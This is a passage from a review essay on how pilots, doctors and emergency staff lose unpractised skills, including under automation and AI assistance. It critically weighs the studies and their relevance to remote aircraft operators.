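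Other flying may also help preserve emergency skills. At the eight-month check, Childs and colleagues looked at nine tasks that the instrument course had not included, such as engine failure and forced landing. The group that had just taken the course did better on all nine than the group that had barely begun it, and six of the differences were statistically significant. The researchers did not control who took the course when, so the groups may have differed in other ways. But if the effect is real, an operator who regularly flies by hand might keep some emergency skill without drilling it, while one who mostly watches a screen would benefit less.

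#### Did they forget what to do or how to do it?

Childs and colleagues suspect that the pilots could still move the controls well enough, and that most of the loss came from forgetting what each stage of a task required. At 24 months, every pilot had failed to understand or comply with at least one air traffic control message. About 91% had failed at least once to tune the correct radio frequency, and 70% had started at least one stall exercise incorrectly.

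The scoring sheet doesn't show why a pilot made an error. A pilot who levels off at the wrong altitude may have forgotten which altitude to fly, forgotten to stop the climb in time, or controlled the aircraft badly, and would get the same mark in each case. The researchers identified the cognitive errors afterwards and give no matching list from certification. The loss on steep turns also counts against their explanation, because steep turns depend mostly on accurate control and the score for them fell by 41 points, more than the average for all tasks. Control skill therefore declined much more here than it did over four months in the Illinois experiment.

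Dropout makes all the later figures less certain. Of the 42 people who started, 33 took the 8-month check, 26 the 16-month check and 21 the last one. If the most motivated pilots were the most likely to return, the true skill losses were larger than those measured, but the report doesn't establish whether this happened.

### Airline pilots after up to two years away

The private pilots had little flying experience. *Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024), a Honeywell study for the FAA, tested 24 airline pilots, most of whom had more than 10,000 flying hours. Eight met the legal requirement for recent experience, eight had last flown an airliner 6 to 12 months earlier, and eight 12 to 24 months earlier. Half of each group flew an Airbus A320 simulator and half a Boeing 737 simulator, all on the same trip from Phoenix to Los Angeles. The researchers divided the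 trip into seven scenarios and questioned the pilots about their thinking after each one.

The clearest losses were in knowledge of the automation. Pilots who had been away often knew what information they wanted but couldn't remember where to find it in the flight management system, the computer that stores the route and helps steer the aircraft along it. Those away for more than a year were also more likely to engage the automatic systems in the wrong mode. They still knew how the aircraft performed and what a normal climb or approach looked like, and those who had often flown from the two airports remembered the local terrain and taxi routes. Finding information, combining it and making estimates seemed to fade more than predicting, planning and communicating.

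The consequences were mild. When air traffic control asked for a faster climb, pilots who had been away took 5 to 8 seconds longer to act. All 24 pilots met the altitude limits during descent and landed from a stable approach. A delay of a few seconds matters little for an airliner climbing at 28,000 feet but can be serious when a remotely operated aircraft is near the ground, as in the Kanoya accident.

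The controller told all 24 pilots to fly a holding pattern, a racetrack-shaped path for aircraft that have to wait, and half programmed it incorrectly. The error rate did not differ by group. Without a group of current pilots for comparison, the errors would have looked like a serious effect of time away. The researchers suggest that differences in original training might be responsible. Another possibility is that current pilots program holds too rarely to stay good at it, in which case the skill had faded even in people who were flying regularly. The study has no record of how often they programmed holds, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations.

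#### What eight pilots per group can show

With eight people in each group, a difference must be at least about 1.5 standard deviations for a standard statistical test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Tatel's line for accuracy predicts a loss of 1.18 standard deviations after a year, so a decline of that size could easily go undetected. It is just as hard to compare how many pilots in each group make a particular error. If none of the eight current pilots makes it, at least five of the eight in another group have to make it before the difference is statistically significant. Lubold and colleagues mostly described what pilots said and did, which is a reasonable way to find out which kinds of error occur but can't establish how common they are or how quickly they increase.

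The groups also differed in age and flying hours. The current pilots were about 53 on average, compared with 63 for those away 6 to 12 months and 65 for those away longer, so age may explain some of the slowness. But the pilots who had been away had more flying hours, which might have hidden some of their loss.

Eleven of the pilots who had been away were tested again after five more months without airline flying. Two forgot to arm the system that captures the approach path, and one of them crossed the path without noticing. Another had to abandon the landing because the flaps were not set. None of them had made these mistakes at the first test, when every approach was stable. However, no current pilots returned for comparison, and the researchers had changed some of the tasks.

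This second test provides weaker evidence on estimation. Three of the five pilots who agreed to a fast climb estimated the required rate incorrectly. Climbing from 26,000 to 32,000 feet in three minutes requires 2,000 feet per minute, but the report gives 1,666 because it takes the difference in altitude as 5,000 feet. If the researchers marked the pilots against that figure, the result means little.

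The study also included no system failures. It measured how well pilots managed a fairly normal flight, so its results are more relevant to how well a remote operator can find her way around a console than to how she would respond to a lost link.

### Can pilots tell what they have forgotten?

If pilots knew which of their skills had faded, they could ask to practise them before they needed them. At the eight-month check, Childs and colleagues asked each pilot to predict how well they would do on every task, and to rate their performance on the same tasks after landing. Across the whole flight, the correlation with actual performance was 0.50 for the predictions and 0.69 for the later ratings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For individual tasks, the correlations averaged only 0.36 and ranged from −0.10 to 0.69.

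So the pilots had some idea of how good they were overall, but much less idea of which tasks they would do badly. The report's abstract calls their ability to judge specific tasks "negligible", which is too harsh for an average correlation of 0.36, though that would still leave close to 90% of the variation in performance on a typical task unexplained. The correlations also don't show whether the pilots were overconfident, because they would be no lower if every pilot had overrated himself by the same amount.

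Lubold and colleagues found a similar problem in much more experienced pilots. Some described doing things that the recordings showed they had not done. One who had been away for more than a year said he "had the comfort and confidence but not the performance". The researchers recommend regular self-assessment, but add that pilots would first need training in how to do it.

A written test can't replace a test in the air. The private pilots' average score on a multiple-choice exam fell from 91.5% at certification to 82.2% eight months later, a much smaller drop than the untrained group's loss of skill in flight. Exam scores correlated only weakly with errors in flight (−0.29, not statistically significant). With about 33 people, the true correlation could be anywhere from roughly zero to moderately strong, so the study doesn't show that exams are useless as predictors. But a manager who relied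 on that exam to decide who was still fit to fly would often have been wrong.

### Fighter pilots who kept working

The main contrary result comes from the F-16 study by Holt and colleagues. The researchers gave teams of four pilots a week of air combat training in networked simulators and retested them after three or six months of normal duty. Of the 27 teams that signed up, 18 (72 pilots) provided complete data. The pilots averaged 930 hours in the F-16.

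None of the mission outcomes changed significantly. The pilots stopped about as many enemy attackers as before, lost about as many of their own aircraft, and scored kills with about the same share of their missiles. The way they launched their weapons did not change significantly either.

Some of the more detailed measures did change, but forgetting can't explain the pattern. The time enemy aircraft spent dangerously close rose by about 42% in teams that returned after three months but fell by about 52% in teams that returned after six months. Four related measures showed the same reversal. There were only 11 teams in one group and 7 in the other, so a few unusual teams could have produced it. Holt and colleagues suggest that the three-month teams may have come back during a quiet spell and the six-month teams during a period of active training.

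They strongly suspect that some decay occurred and the study did not detect it. One of their reasons is a ceiling effect. By the end of the training week, the pilots were winning virtually every mission, so they could have lost some spare ability without their scores dropping. This is plausible, but a loss that still leaves pilots winning nearly every mission is not very worrying, unless real missions are harder than the simulated ones.

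The small sample is a better reason for doubt. Holt and colleagues report that performance was slightly worse on most measures, and they expect that these changes would have been statistically significant in a larger study. That may be right, but they don't give the size of the changes in mission outcomes, so it is hard to judge how large a loss they could have missed.

Their other main explanation is that the pilots kept practising. They flew and trained throughout, and some may have prepared specially for the return visit. It seems most likely that ordinary work kept the skill at a usable level, but the researchers can't confirm this because none of the pilots completed the weekly activity log they were asked to keep. Nobody knows how much practice was enough, or which parts of the job provided it.

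The result is reassuring for remote operators only where their ordinary work resembles the emergency. The researchers tested air combat skills, which F-16 pilots train for as part of their normal duties, but a remote operator may never have to deal with a lost link during routine work.

### Motor skill, cognitive skill and experience

The common rule that people keep motor skills and forget procedures fits the Illinois students after four months. It fits the private pilots less well, because their steep turns and instrument climbs had deteriorated badly after two years. Remote operators who handle a contingency through menus and commands depend less on manual control, but those whose procedures include flying the aircraft by hand can't assume they will keep that skill through a long period without practice.

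Gardlin and Sitterley argue that people remember a task better when its parts are well organised in space and time, and that procedures in experiments often lack this organisation. They therefore reject the idea that motor and procedural tasks are fundamentally different. The Illinois results offer some support. Students lost about half as much skill on the steps they performed while flying as on the others, perhaps because they could see from the flight what came next. If so, operators should remember a contingency procedure longer when each step visibly leads to the next than when the steps are an arbitrary list.

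Experience seems to help less than recent practice. Childs and colleagues describe an earlier study of private and commercial pilots by Hollister and others, in which the best predictor of performance was how often a pilot had flown since certification. Total flying hours were the second-best predictor and mattered most among pilots with few hours. In the F-16 study, more experienced pilots lost less skill on only two detailed measures, and the researchers tested so many that this could be chance. The airline pilots who had been away averaged more than 20,000 flying hours but still struggled to find pages in a computer they had once used every day.

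None of these studies gave experienced pilots a sudden emergency after months without practising it. The nearest evidence is a US National Transportation Safety Board study, cited by Childs and colleagues, of crashes that followed an engine failure in light twin-engine aircraft. Many of the pilots had more than 3,000 hours, and the Board concluded that a lack of recurrent training might have contributed more than poor initial training. Accident records can't show how many similar pilots coped, so this is weak evidence of how often pilots fail to cope. But it suggests that someone can fly for years and still lose a skill that ordinary flights never require. The same may be true of pilots who leave a task to the automation, the subject of *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014).

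## Tests of working professionals whose automation does the task

Unlike a grounded pilot, a pilot who supervises an autopilot sees the instruments and the route every working day, and her airline expects her to check what the automation does. If this work preserves her skills, a remote operator might also stay ready for a contingency by doing her job.

### Flying a 747 without its computers

For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, the NASA psychologist Stephen Casner and three colleagues tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, including 623 in the past year. Each flew with a second pilot who carried out instructions but gave no advice.

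The researchers first compared three levels of automation: autopilot, steering by hand with a flight director (a display that shows pilots which way to move the controls), and steering by hand using only the basic instruments. Eleven of the 16 pilots said they at least sometimes practised hand flying with the flight director on, but only two said they ever practised without it.

Most of the pilots' hand flying was acceptable. During the arrival, they strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude in 2% of cases with the autopilot and 10% in each of the hand-flown conditions, a difference that was not statistically significant. On the final approach without the flight director, one pilot went fully off the sideways guidance, and pilots went fully off the vertical guidance twice. The pilots noticed at once and abandoned the approach.

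They had most trouble with speed after a missed approach, where they made errors in 38% of cases in one hand-flown condition and 6% in the other. (The paper's table gives the higher rate for flying without the flight director, but its text gives it for flying with it.)

The researchers then took away the flight management computer, so the pilots had to navigate by tuning radio beacons one at a time, working out when they had reached each point and deciding what came next. All 16 had learned this thoroughly early in their careers, but none still practised it.

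| Task without the flight computer | Errors |
|---|---|
| Tune the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Fly to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Keep to the assigned speed | 0 of 32 |
| Keep to the assigned altitude | 5 of 32 |
| Set the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Identify the point for abandoning the approach | 7 of 16 |
| Stay above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Fly the published heading afterwards | 6 of 16 |

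Only one pilot completed the flight without any of these errors. The altitude errors averaged almost 4,700 feet, because four pilots read an altitude aloud from the chart but never descended to it. Some lapses appear twice in the table, because the four pilots who had not set the course were also among the seven who missed the point for abandoning the approach.

Almost all the pilots could still work the radio equipment, so they hadn't forgotten that procedure. They made mistakes when they failed to return to the chart, work out where they were and decide what to do next. The flight computer normally does all of this automatically.

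#### Faults with the alerts switched off

Casner and colleagues also introduced three instrument faults, after secretly disabling the system that would normally announce them.

| Pilots, out of 16 | Slow altimeter | Wrong heading | Wrong airspeed on every display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said that something was wrong | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| Checked other instruments | 11 | 10 | 15 |
| Identified the fault | 13 | 9 | 15 |
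| Left the assigned altitude or heading, or set off the stall warning | 12 | 6 | 15 |

Nearly all the pilots noticed each fault but handled the faults much less well. With the airspeed fault, 15 pilots worked out what was wrong and 15 set off the stall warning, which shakes the control column. Half of the pilots set it off at least four times, and one did so 13 times. At the first warning, 14 lowered the nose but only 5 added thrust.

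Seven pilots said their airline's recurrent training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings, but they did no better than the others on any of the three faults. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar failures.

#### Wandering thoughts

Roughly every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the current task, the flight in general or something else. They were thinking about something else 20% of the time with the autopilot on, 12% when steering with the flight director and 7% when steering without it. This fell to 5% when they had to navigate without the flight computer.

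Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Mind-wandering was not significantly related to errors in hand flying. Casner and colleagues infer that pilots may keep their cognitive skills if they follow what the automation is doing, but may lose them if they set it up and stop paying attention.

This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. With 16 pilots, the true correlation for navigation could be from about 0.1 to 0.8. A pilot whose attention drifts in the simulator may miss a turn at that moment without having lost any skill. Drifting attention is a less convincing explanation for the stall warning results, because the researchers didn't ask about thoughts during the faults. But less conscientious pilots might both daydream more and handle faults worse, regardless of how much they had forgotten.

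### Why one test session can't show a decline

Nobody had tested these pilots on the same tasks when they finished training, so some may never have been any better. There was also no comparison group of pilots who still navigated by beacon. Such a group can change the conclusion completely, as it did for the holding-pattern errors in the Honeywell study.

The study is also weaker evidence than it first appears that motor skills outlast cognitive ones, because the pilots had practised the better-preserved skill more recently. Most of them still did some hand flying, but none navigated by beacon.

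The session measured how ready these pilots were on that day. Although they worked full time, flew often and had thousands of hours of experience, most made serious navigation errors without the automation. An airline would need to know this whether the cause was forgetting or poor original training.

### When the emergency doesn't look like the training

An earlier experiment by Casner, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), comes closer to separating what pilots remember from what they can use. They gave 18 airline pilots three emergencies that recurrent training covers: an aerodynamic stall, wind shear near the ground and an engine failure on take-off. The pilots faced each emergency both as they knew it from training and in a form they did not expect.

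When the emergencies came in the familiar form, the pilots responded appropriately and similarly. When the same emergencies came unexpectedly, their responses were less appropriate and varied widely. Forgetting the steps can't be the main reason, because the same pilots could carry them out when they knew what was coming. But the unexpected versions also changed the circumstances, so some of the difficulty may have come from a harder situation rather than surprise.

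A likely explanation is that people learn a procedure together with the cue that starts it. A pilot practising a stall usually knows one is coming, because an instructor has just told him to slow the aircraft down. He gets plenty of practice at the recovery and almost none at recognising a stall or choosing between responses. In flight he has to do both before he can recover, and the cue may look quite different. That may be why the crew at Kanoya didn't recognise their lost link.

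A simple way to see how far an announced test could overstate readiness is to split success into two parts:

chance of success = chance of recognising the emergency in time × chance of then completing the procedure

Suppose, using invented figures, that 95% of operators can complete a lost-link procedure at the end of training when an examiner announces the failure, and 85% can six months later. Suppose also that only 70% would recognise a real lost link in time if it first appeared as a frozen screen. About 67% would then handle the real failure successfully at the end of training, and about 60% after six months. The announced test shows roughly how fast performance falls, but overstates performance at six months by about 25 points.

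If recognition fades as well, from 70% to 50%, real success after six months drops to about 43%. The announced test would then miss most of the decline too. Nobody has measured how quickly pilots lose the ability to recognise an unfamiliar version of an emergency, so it isn't clear which case is closer to the truth.

### Recent hand flying matters more than a long career

The pilots Casner tested had habits too similar to show how much practice a skill needs. Long-haul and short-haul pilots make a better comparison, because both supervise automation but long-haul pilots land far less often.

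In *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues (2014) tested 27 long-haul captains and 30 short-haul first officers from one European airline. The airline scheduled the pilots for the test, so the sample did not depend on confident pilots volunteering. After a missed approach, the autopilot and flight director failed, and the pilots had to fly the landing by hand.

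| | Long-haul captains | Short-haul first officers |
|---|---|---|
| Average flying hours | 15,020 | 3,374 |
| Average years since flight school | 24.6 | 4.5 |
| Average landings in the past 30 days | 3.4 | 16.6 |
| Strayed beyond the licensing limits | 7 of 27 | 2 of 30 |

The captains did worse despite having more than four times the experience. The difference in failures could be due to chance (an exact test gives a p-value of about 0.07). The difference in accuracy is much less likely to be, since the captains' typical deviations from the approach path were more than twice as large.

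The groups differed in several ways besides recent practice. The captains were 20 years older on average and flew a simulated Airbus A340, which weighs over four times as much as the first officers' A320. The captains' last two simulator sessions had focused more on command decisions, while the first officers had practised flying by hand.

Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, separated some of these factors in a larger study. They tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots, this time with captains and first officers from both long-haul and short-haul fleets. Fleet type predicted accuracy best, and long-haul pilots were less accurate. Recent practice was a significantly stronger predictor than total flying hours, hours on the aircraft type or time since flight school. The captains' age and rank therefore cannot explain the whole result, although fleets may still differ in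 other ways, such as the aircraft they use.

Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, reached the same conclusion using a different method. He had airline pilots fly a demanding task by hand, and an examiner judged a significant proportion of them to be poor at it. Their performance depended on how much they had recently flown by hand, rather than on their longer-term manual experience. This was also true of their control of airspeed, which investigators have linked to many accidents involving poor manual flying. The work was later published in a journal as Ebbatson, Harris and colleagues (2010), *The relationship between manual handling performance and recent flying experience*.

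None of these researchers assigned pilots to fly by hand more or less often. Pilots who are good at it may enjoy it and choose to do it more, which would make practice look more useful than it is. This is a bigger problem for Ebbatson's result than for the fleet comparisons, because pilots' schedules largely determine how many landings they make.

#### Largely intact, or eroded?

The results on hand-flying skills are closer than the researchers' descriptions suggest. Casner and colleagues describe the skills as largely intact, whereas Haslbeck and Hoermann say they erode. Casner and colleagues counted an approach-path error only when the guidance needle reached the end of its scale, and found three such errors among 16 pilots flying without the flight director. Haslbeck and Kirchner used a tighter limit of one dot on the scale, which about a quarter of the long-haul captains exceeded. Both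 sets of results are consistent with pilots flying less precisely but usually still being able to land the aircraft.

Pilots can easily overlook a loss of precision in their manual flying. Flight Safety Foundation's *Diminishing Skills?* describes a study in which 30 airline pilots flew five basic instrument manoeuvres without automation. They believed they had kept a high degree of skill, but their performance on all five manoeuvres was below the standard for an airline pilot's certificate.

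Meeting a legal minimum for recent practice doesn't guarantee precision either. US rules require an airline pilot to have made at least three take-offs and landings in the aircraft type within the past 90 days, according to *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026). Haslbeck and Kirchner's long-haul captains averaged more than three landings in 30 days, or about ten in 90, yet seven of them strayed beyond the licensing limits. In 2013 the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines to give pilots more hand flying, but three years later government auditors found that the regulator was poorly placed to know how often pilots flew by hand.

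### Doctors who work with and without AI

The pilot studies compare different people at one time, whereas a study of colonoscopy compared the same professionals before and after they started using automation. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen. The adenoma detection rate is the percentage of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

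Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) in the three months before the centres introduced AI software to 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

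Even if the software caused this fall, ordinary forgetting probably doesn't explain it. The software was on or off depending on the date, and in the second period the doctors did 47% of their examinations without it. That is far more practice than a remote operator gets at handling a lost link. Budzyń and colleagues think the doctors may have come to rely on the software and so become less motivated and focused when it was off. Such a change of habit could appear much faster than skill decay, and might also wear off faster.

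#### Other explanations for the fall

The two periods differed in more than the software. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, and the centres used the freed slots for patients from their waiting lists. They did about 74% more examinations in the second period, so they may have seen different kinds of patient, or the doctors may have hurried. Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long each doctor spent looking. They adjusted for the patients' age and sex and still found a fall, but the reason for the examination was unknown in more than a third of cases. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives seasonal variation as another possible explanation. Centres that never adopted the software would have helped to test these explanations, but the study included none.

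The examinations done with AI give another reason to suspect that the patients changed. The detection rate in those examinations was 25.3%, also below the 28.4% from before the software arrived. Randomised trials have found that such software raises detection by about eight points on average. If it helped at all in Poland, the patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas. This isn't conclusive, because many observational studies have found no benefit from the software, and the difference between 25.3% and 28.4% could be chance.

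The fall was also uneven. Among the doctors, the five women's rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%. The five women therefore account for about two-thirds of the shortfall. Their high starting rate may have been partly luck, in which case some of the drop would have happened anyway.

In a letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept that the doctors' skills changed but object to calling the change simply a loss. They suggest that doctors who can rely on the software to spot growths may pay more attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They argue that this shift becomes unsafe if nobody preserves the skills needed when the software is off or wrong, so they recommend regular practice without it. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had designed their study to generate hypotheses rather than settle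 the matter.

#### Attempts to find the same effect

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI software, while they used it and after they lost it. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp (a growth of any kind) at least 5 millimetres across.

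| | Before | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. That comparison accounted for differences between the doctors but not between their patients. The less experienced doctors saw older patients in the last phase, which could have hidden a small loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall to about 23%, so a moderate loss is possible, but one as large as the Polish loss looks unlikely.

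The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because the Polish doctors were switching between aided and unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using the software altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary, but their design would make a temporary loss hard to see. The experienced doctors averaged about 174 examinations each in the last phase, so if they did badly in the first ten and then recovered, their overall results would barely change. Even a temporary loss could matter for a remote operator who loses a link, because the operator doesn't get that many attempts to recover the skill.

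*Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial, discusses a three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues that also found no decline in unaided detection. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. However, the research team included developers of the software, and three years is long enough for ordinary learning to hide a loss. Together, these studies make a lasting loss of skill among doctors who keep doing unaided examinations seem less likely than the Polish figures alone do.

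### Does supervision count as practice?

Supervising automation probably maintains skill at the tasks the supervisor still does. A pilot who talks to air traffic control or enters a route while the autopilot flies is practising those tasks in full. For accurate hand control, watching seems to be a poor substitute for practice. Long-haul captains spend thousands of hours watching an autopilot hold the aircraft steady, yet they flew less accurately than first officers who had much less experience but had landed more recently.

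Keeping track of the aircraft's position is a less clear case. An operator who works out the next turn before the screen shows it does much of what a manual navigator does, and the link between wandering thoughts and navigation errors is consistent with the idea that this helps. But Casner and colleagues doubt whether people can keep their minds on a system that seldom fails, and a remote operator can look attentive for a whole shift without making any predictions.

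Supervising automation gives operators the least practice at diagnosing faults and starting emergency procedures, because a normal flight has almost no faults to diagnose. It may help them learn what a normal flight looks like and so notice changes. The 747 pilots noticed nearly every fault, but most still followed a faulty altimeter away from their assigned altitude.

To test how much active supervision helps, researchers could assign some operators to predict the aircraft's next action throughout their shifts and others to monitor as usual, then give both groups an unannounced fault several months later. They would also need a score from the end of training, which the 747 study lacked.

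## Emergency skills in medicine and industry, and trials of refresher practice

Only about one newborn in a thousand needs chest compressions, so hospital staff get little practice at giving them. Parthey, Goldhahn and colleagues (2026), in *Web-based versus simulation-based refresher training in newborn life support*, studied 189 German doctors, nurses and midwives responsible for newborn emergencies. Half had never given a newborn chest compressions or seen anyone do it, and nearly two-thirds had no experience of using adrenaline.

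Like remote operators, these staff may wait years for the emergency they trained for. Medical researchers can randomly assign people to practise every month, once a year or not at all, which the researchers in the flying studies did not do. Other researchers have run similar experiments with simulated industrial plants.

### How quickly emergency medical skills fade

A cricothyroidotomy is a cut into the front of the neck to let air in when a patient can't breathe any other way. In *Surgery and technical skill decay*, De Andres Crespo, Lykoudis and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment by Kraemer in which 46 US Navy medical corpsmen learned the procedure on a simulator and each came back for one retest.

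| Months since training | Refresher in between | Met the performance standard |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | None | 32% |
| 12 | None | 14% |
| 24 | One session | 60% |

The percentages fit 7 of 22 people at 6 months, 2 of 14 at 12 months and 6 of 10 in the refreshed group. With groups this small, the drop between 6 and 12 months could easily be chance. The gap between the 12-month group and the refreshed group is harder to attribute to chance (an exact test gives a p-value of about 0.03). All three groups, including the refreshed one, took longer over the procedure than they had in training.

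This is one of the more relevant results for remote operators, because the procedure is rare and urgent and the corpsmen had no earlier retest to refresh their skills. It suggests that most people can fall below standard within six months, at least on a procedure that also requires manual skill.

Other emergency skills seem to last longer. Oskar, Prehoda and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Skills Decay in Emergency Medicine*, reviewed 37 studies of emergency doctors, with very mixed results:

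| Skill | People tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Resuscitating a child | 107 emergency doctors | Worse by 6 months, no benefit left after 4 years |
| Basic CPR | 38 emergency staff | Kept at 6 months, worse at 12 without a refresher |
| Starting a mechanical CPR device | 112 emergency staff | Worse at 6 months without a refresher |
| Inserting three rescue airway devices | 40 trainee doctors | Kept at 12 months |
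| Intubation with a video camera | 16 trainee doctors | Kept at 6 months |

The airway device result is encouraging because the researchers retested the trainees without warning. But trainees in an emergency department may well use airway equipment at work, so they might have been practising. The studies also used different standards (the time taken, a checklist or an expert's opinion), so "kept at 6 months" can mean different things in different rows.

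Oskar and colleagues found that few of the 37 studies were designed mainly to measure skill decay, and many followed people for only a short time. Only six were randomized, and there was little evidence on fully qualified doctors or those outside teaching hospitals. The review also left out decision-making and clinical reasoning, so it is a poor guide to how long a remote operator would remain able to diagnose a fault, even if it is right about how long people can perform a procedure.

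Main and Anderson (2023), in *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia*, cite an earlier review that concluded that clinical skills decline between 6 and 18 months after training, most steeply at first. They found that airway and defibrillation skills declined at 4 to 6 months, but that people could still insert dialysis catheters well for about a year.

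They also report that experienced surgeons retained a keyhole-surgery skill well, while novices fell back to their pre-training level. De Andres Crespo and colleagues describe what appears to be the same experiment, and say that the experts kept operating every day while the novices did no keyhole surgery. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about whether experience protects an unused skill.

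It is also unclear how far the loss continues. *The Effect of "Online–Simulation–Bedside" Three-Step Teaching Method* cites a study of 205 medical students in which average retention of CPR was 90% after one month, 74% after 18 months, 62% after 30 and 61% after 42. Retention appears to level off there, unlike in Tatel's straight-line declines. But the emergency doctors who learned to resuscitate children had lost the whole benefit after four years.

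### Speed can return while quality stays low

Schildt, Pohjola and colleagues (2026), in *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training*, followed up 25 medical students who had taken an eight-hour course in stitching under magnification. None had done more than an hour of this work since. The students put 12 tiny stitches in a silicone tube, and the researchers compared the results with the students' scores from before and after the course.

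| Measure | Share of the training gain kept after a year | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 76% | 60 to 86% |
| Fewer errors | 68% | 25 to 92% |
| Quality rating | 60% | 25 to 75% |

These losses are smaller than we would expect from Tatel's pooled figures, since his half-loss times are all about 13 months or less. Schildt and colleagues offered the students a teaching video just before the test, which probably helped their performance. But the students had done six warm-up stitches before the original tests and none before this one, which would make the loss look larger.

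After a break of about five minutes, the students repeated the task. They were again as fast as at the end of the course, but their quality rating was still lower. They also made a median of five more errors than after the course, though that difference could be due to chance.

Joosten, Hillemans and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of continuous at-home training of minimally invasive surgical skills*, found a larger loss of quality in half the time. They trained 38 students and doctors in keyhole stitching for nine hours over two weeks, then randomly assigned them to practise at home every two weeks or not at all.

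| Stitching task (median) | Before training | End of training | 3 months | 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time with practice | 661 s | 218 s | 221 s | 189 s |
| Time without practice | 611 s | 196 s | 289 s | 309 s |
| Quality score with practice (lower is better) | 38 | 20 | 17 | 17 |
| Quality score without practice (lower is better) | 34 | 20 | 25 | 30 |

Based on these medians, the people who didn't practise kept about 73% of their gain in speed after six months but only about 29% of their gain in quality, while the group that practised lost nothing. Most of those who didn't practise broke the rules by warming up before the test, typically with two runs, so their loss on a first attempt was probably greater.

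If the same is true of console work, a training manager who only times the lost-link procedure could miss much of the decline in skill, because an operator might work through the screens almost as quickly as before but make more mistakes.

### How often people need to practise

CPR is a convenient skill for comparing practice schedules because a manikin with sensors can measure every compression. In *Optimal training frequency for acquisition and retention of high-quality CPR skills* (2018), Anderson and colleagues randomly assigned people to practise at one of four intervals for a year. In each session, participants did two-minute runs with live feedback and coaching until they achieved an excellent one or had done three. A run was excellent if at least 90% of compressions had the right depth and rate and fully released the chest.

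| Practice interval | Excellent CPR at 12 months |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 58% |
| 3 months | 26% |
| 6 months | 21% |
| 12 months | 15% |

Monthly practice was clearly best. The results for the other three intervals are too close to rank, because with 167 participants each group had only about 42 people. Even with monthly practice, 42% of people missed the standard, although the standard is strict and CPR that is less than excellent can still help a patient.

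The monthly group had also practised more often in total and more recently. *Training interval in cardiopulmonary resuscitation* (Oermann, Krusmark and colleagues, 2020) gave every group four sessions, to separate the effect of the schedule from that of the amount of practice. It enrolled 475 US nursing students, of whom 396 finished. Each session began with a test without feedback, and the pass mark was 75.

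| Gap between sessions | Compressions, first session | Compressions, fourth session | Rescue breaths, first session | Rescue breaths, fourth session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 62 | 90 | 18 | 88 |
| 1 week | 55 | 88 | 16 | 85 |
| 1 month | 55 | 83 | 18 | 78 |
| 3 months | 60 | 81 | 23 | 68 |

All the students held a CPR certificate when they started, yet the average score in every group was below the pass mark for both skills.

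Shorter gaps led to higher scores, but the students who practised daily took their fourth test one day after their last session, while the quarterly group had waited three months. The trial therefore can't show which schedule would leave people best prepared half a year later. The quarterly group did keep some of what they learned each time, as their average scores for rescue breaths at the start of successive sessions were 23, 44, 61 and 68. They were still below the pass mark after nine months.

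This trial is weaker support for spaced practice than Lee (2026) suggests in *Training interval, feedback, and retention in cardiopulmonary resuscitation education*. Lee lists it as evidence that spaced practice preserves compression depth better than massed practice (all in one go) after three months, but the trial had no massed group, and by the fourth session its four schedules did not differ in compression depth.

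In a later trial, *Analysis of acquisition and retention of cardiopulmonary resuscitation skills*, Silva, Couto and colleagues (2025) compared practice every three months with practice every six and found no difference. Average overall scores were about 96% and 95%, and the researchers conclude that practice every six months may be enough. In Anderson's trial, however, only 21% of people who practised every six months reached the excellent standard. Whether an interval is short enough depends on the standard required, so an organisation has to decide what an operator must be able to do before it can choose an interval.

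*What can be learned from the literature about intervals and strategies*, a review of retraining in CPR for children, reports that as little as two minutes of practice a month might help staff keep the skill. It also reports that frequent sessions can lead many people to drop out.

### What a single refresher can do

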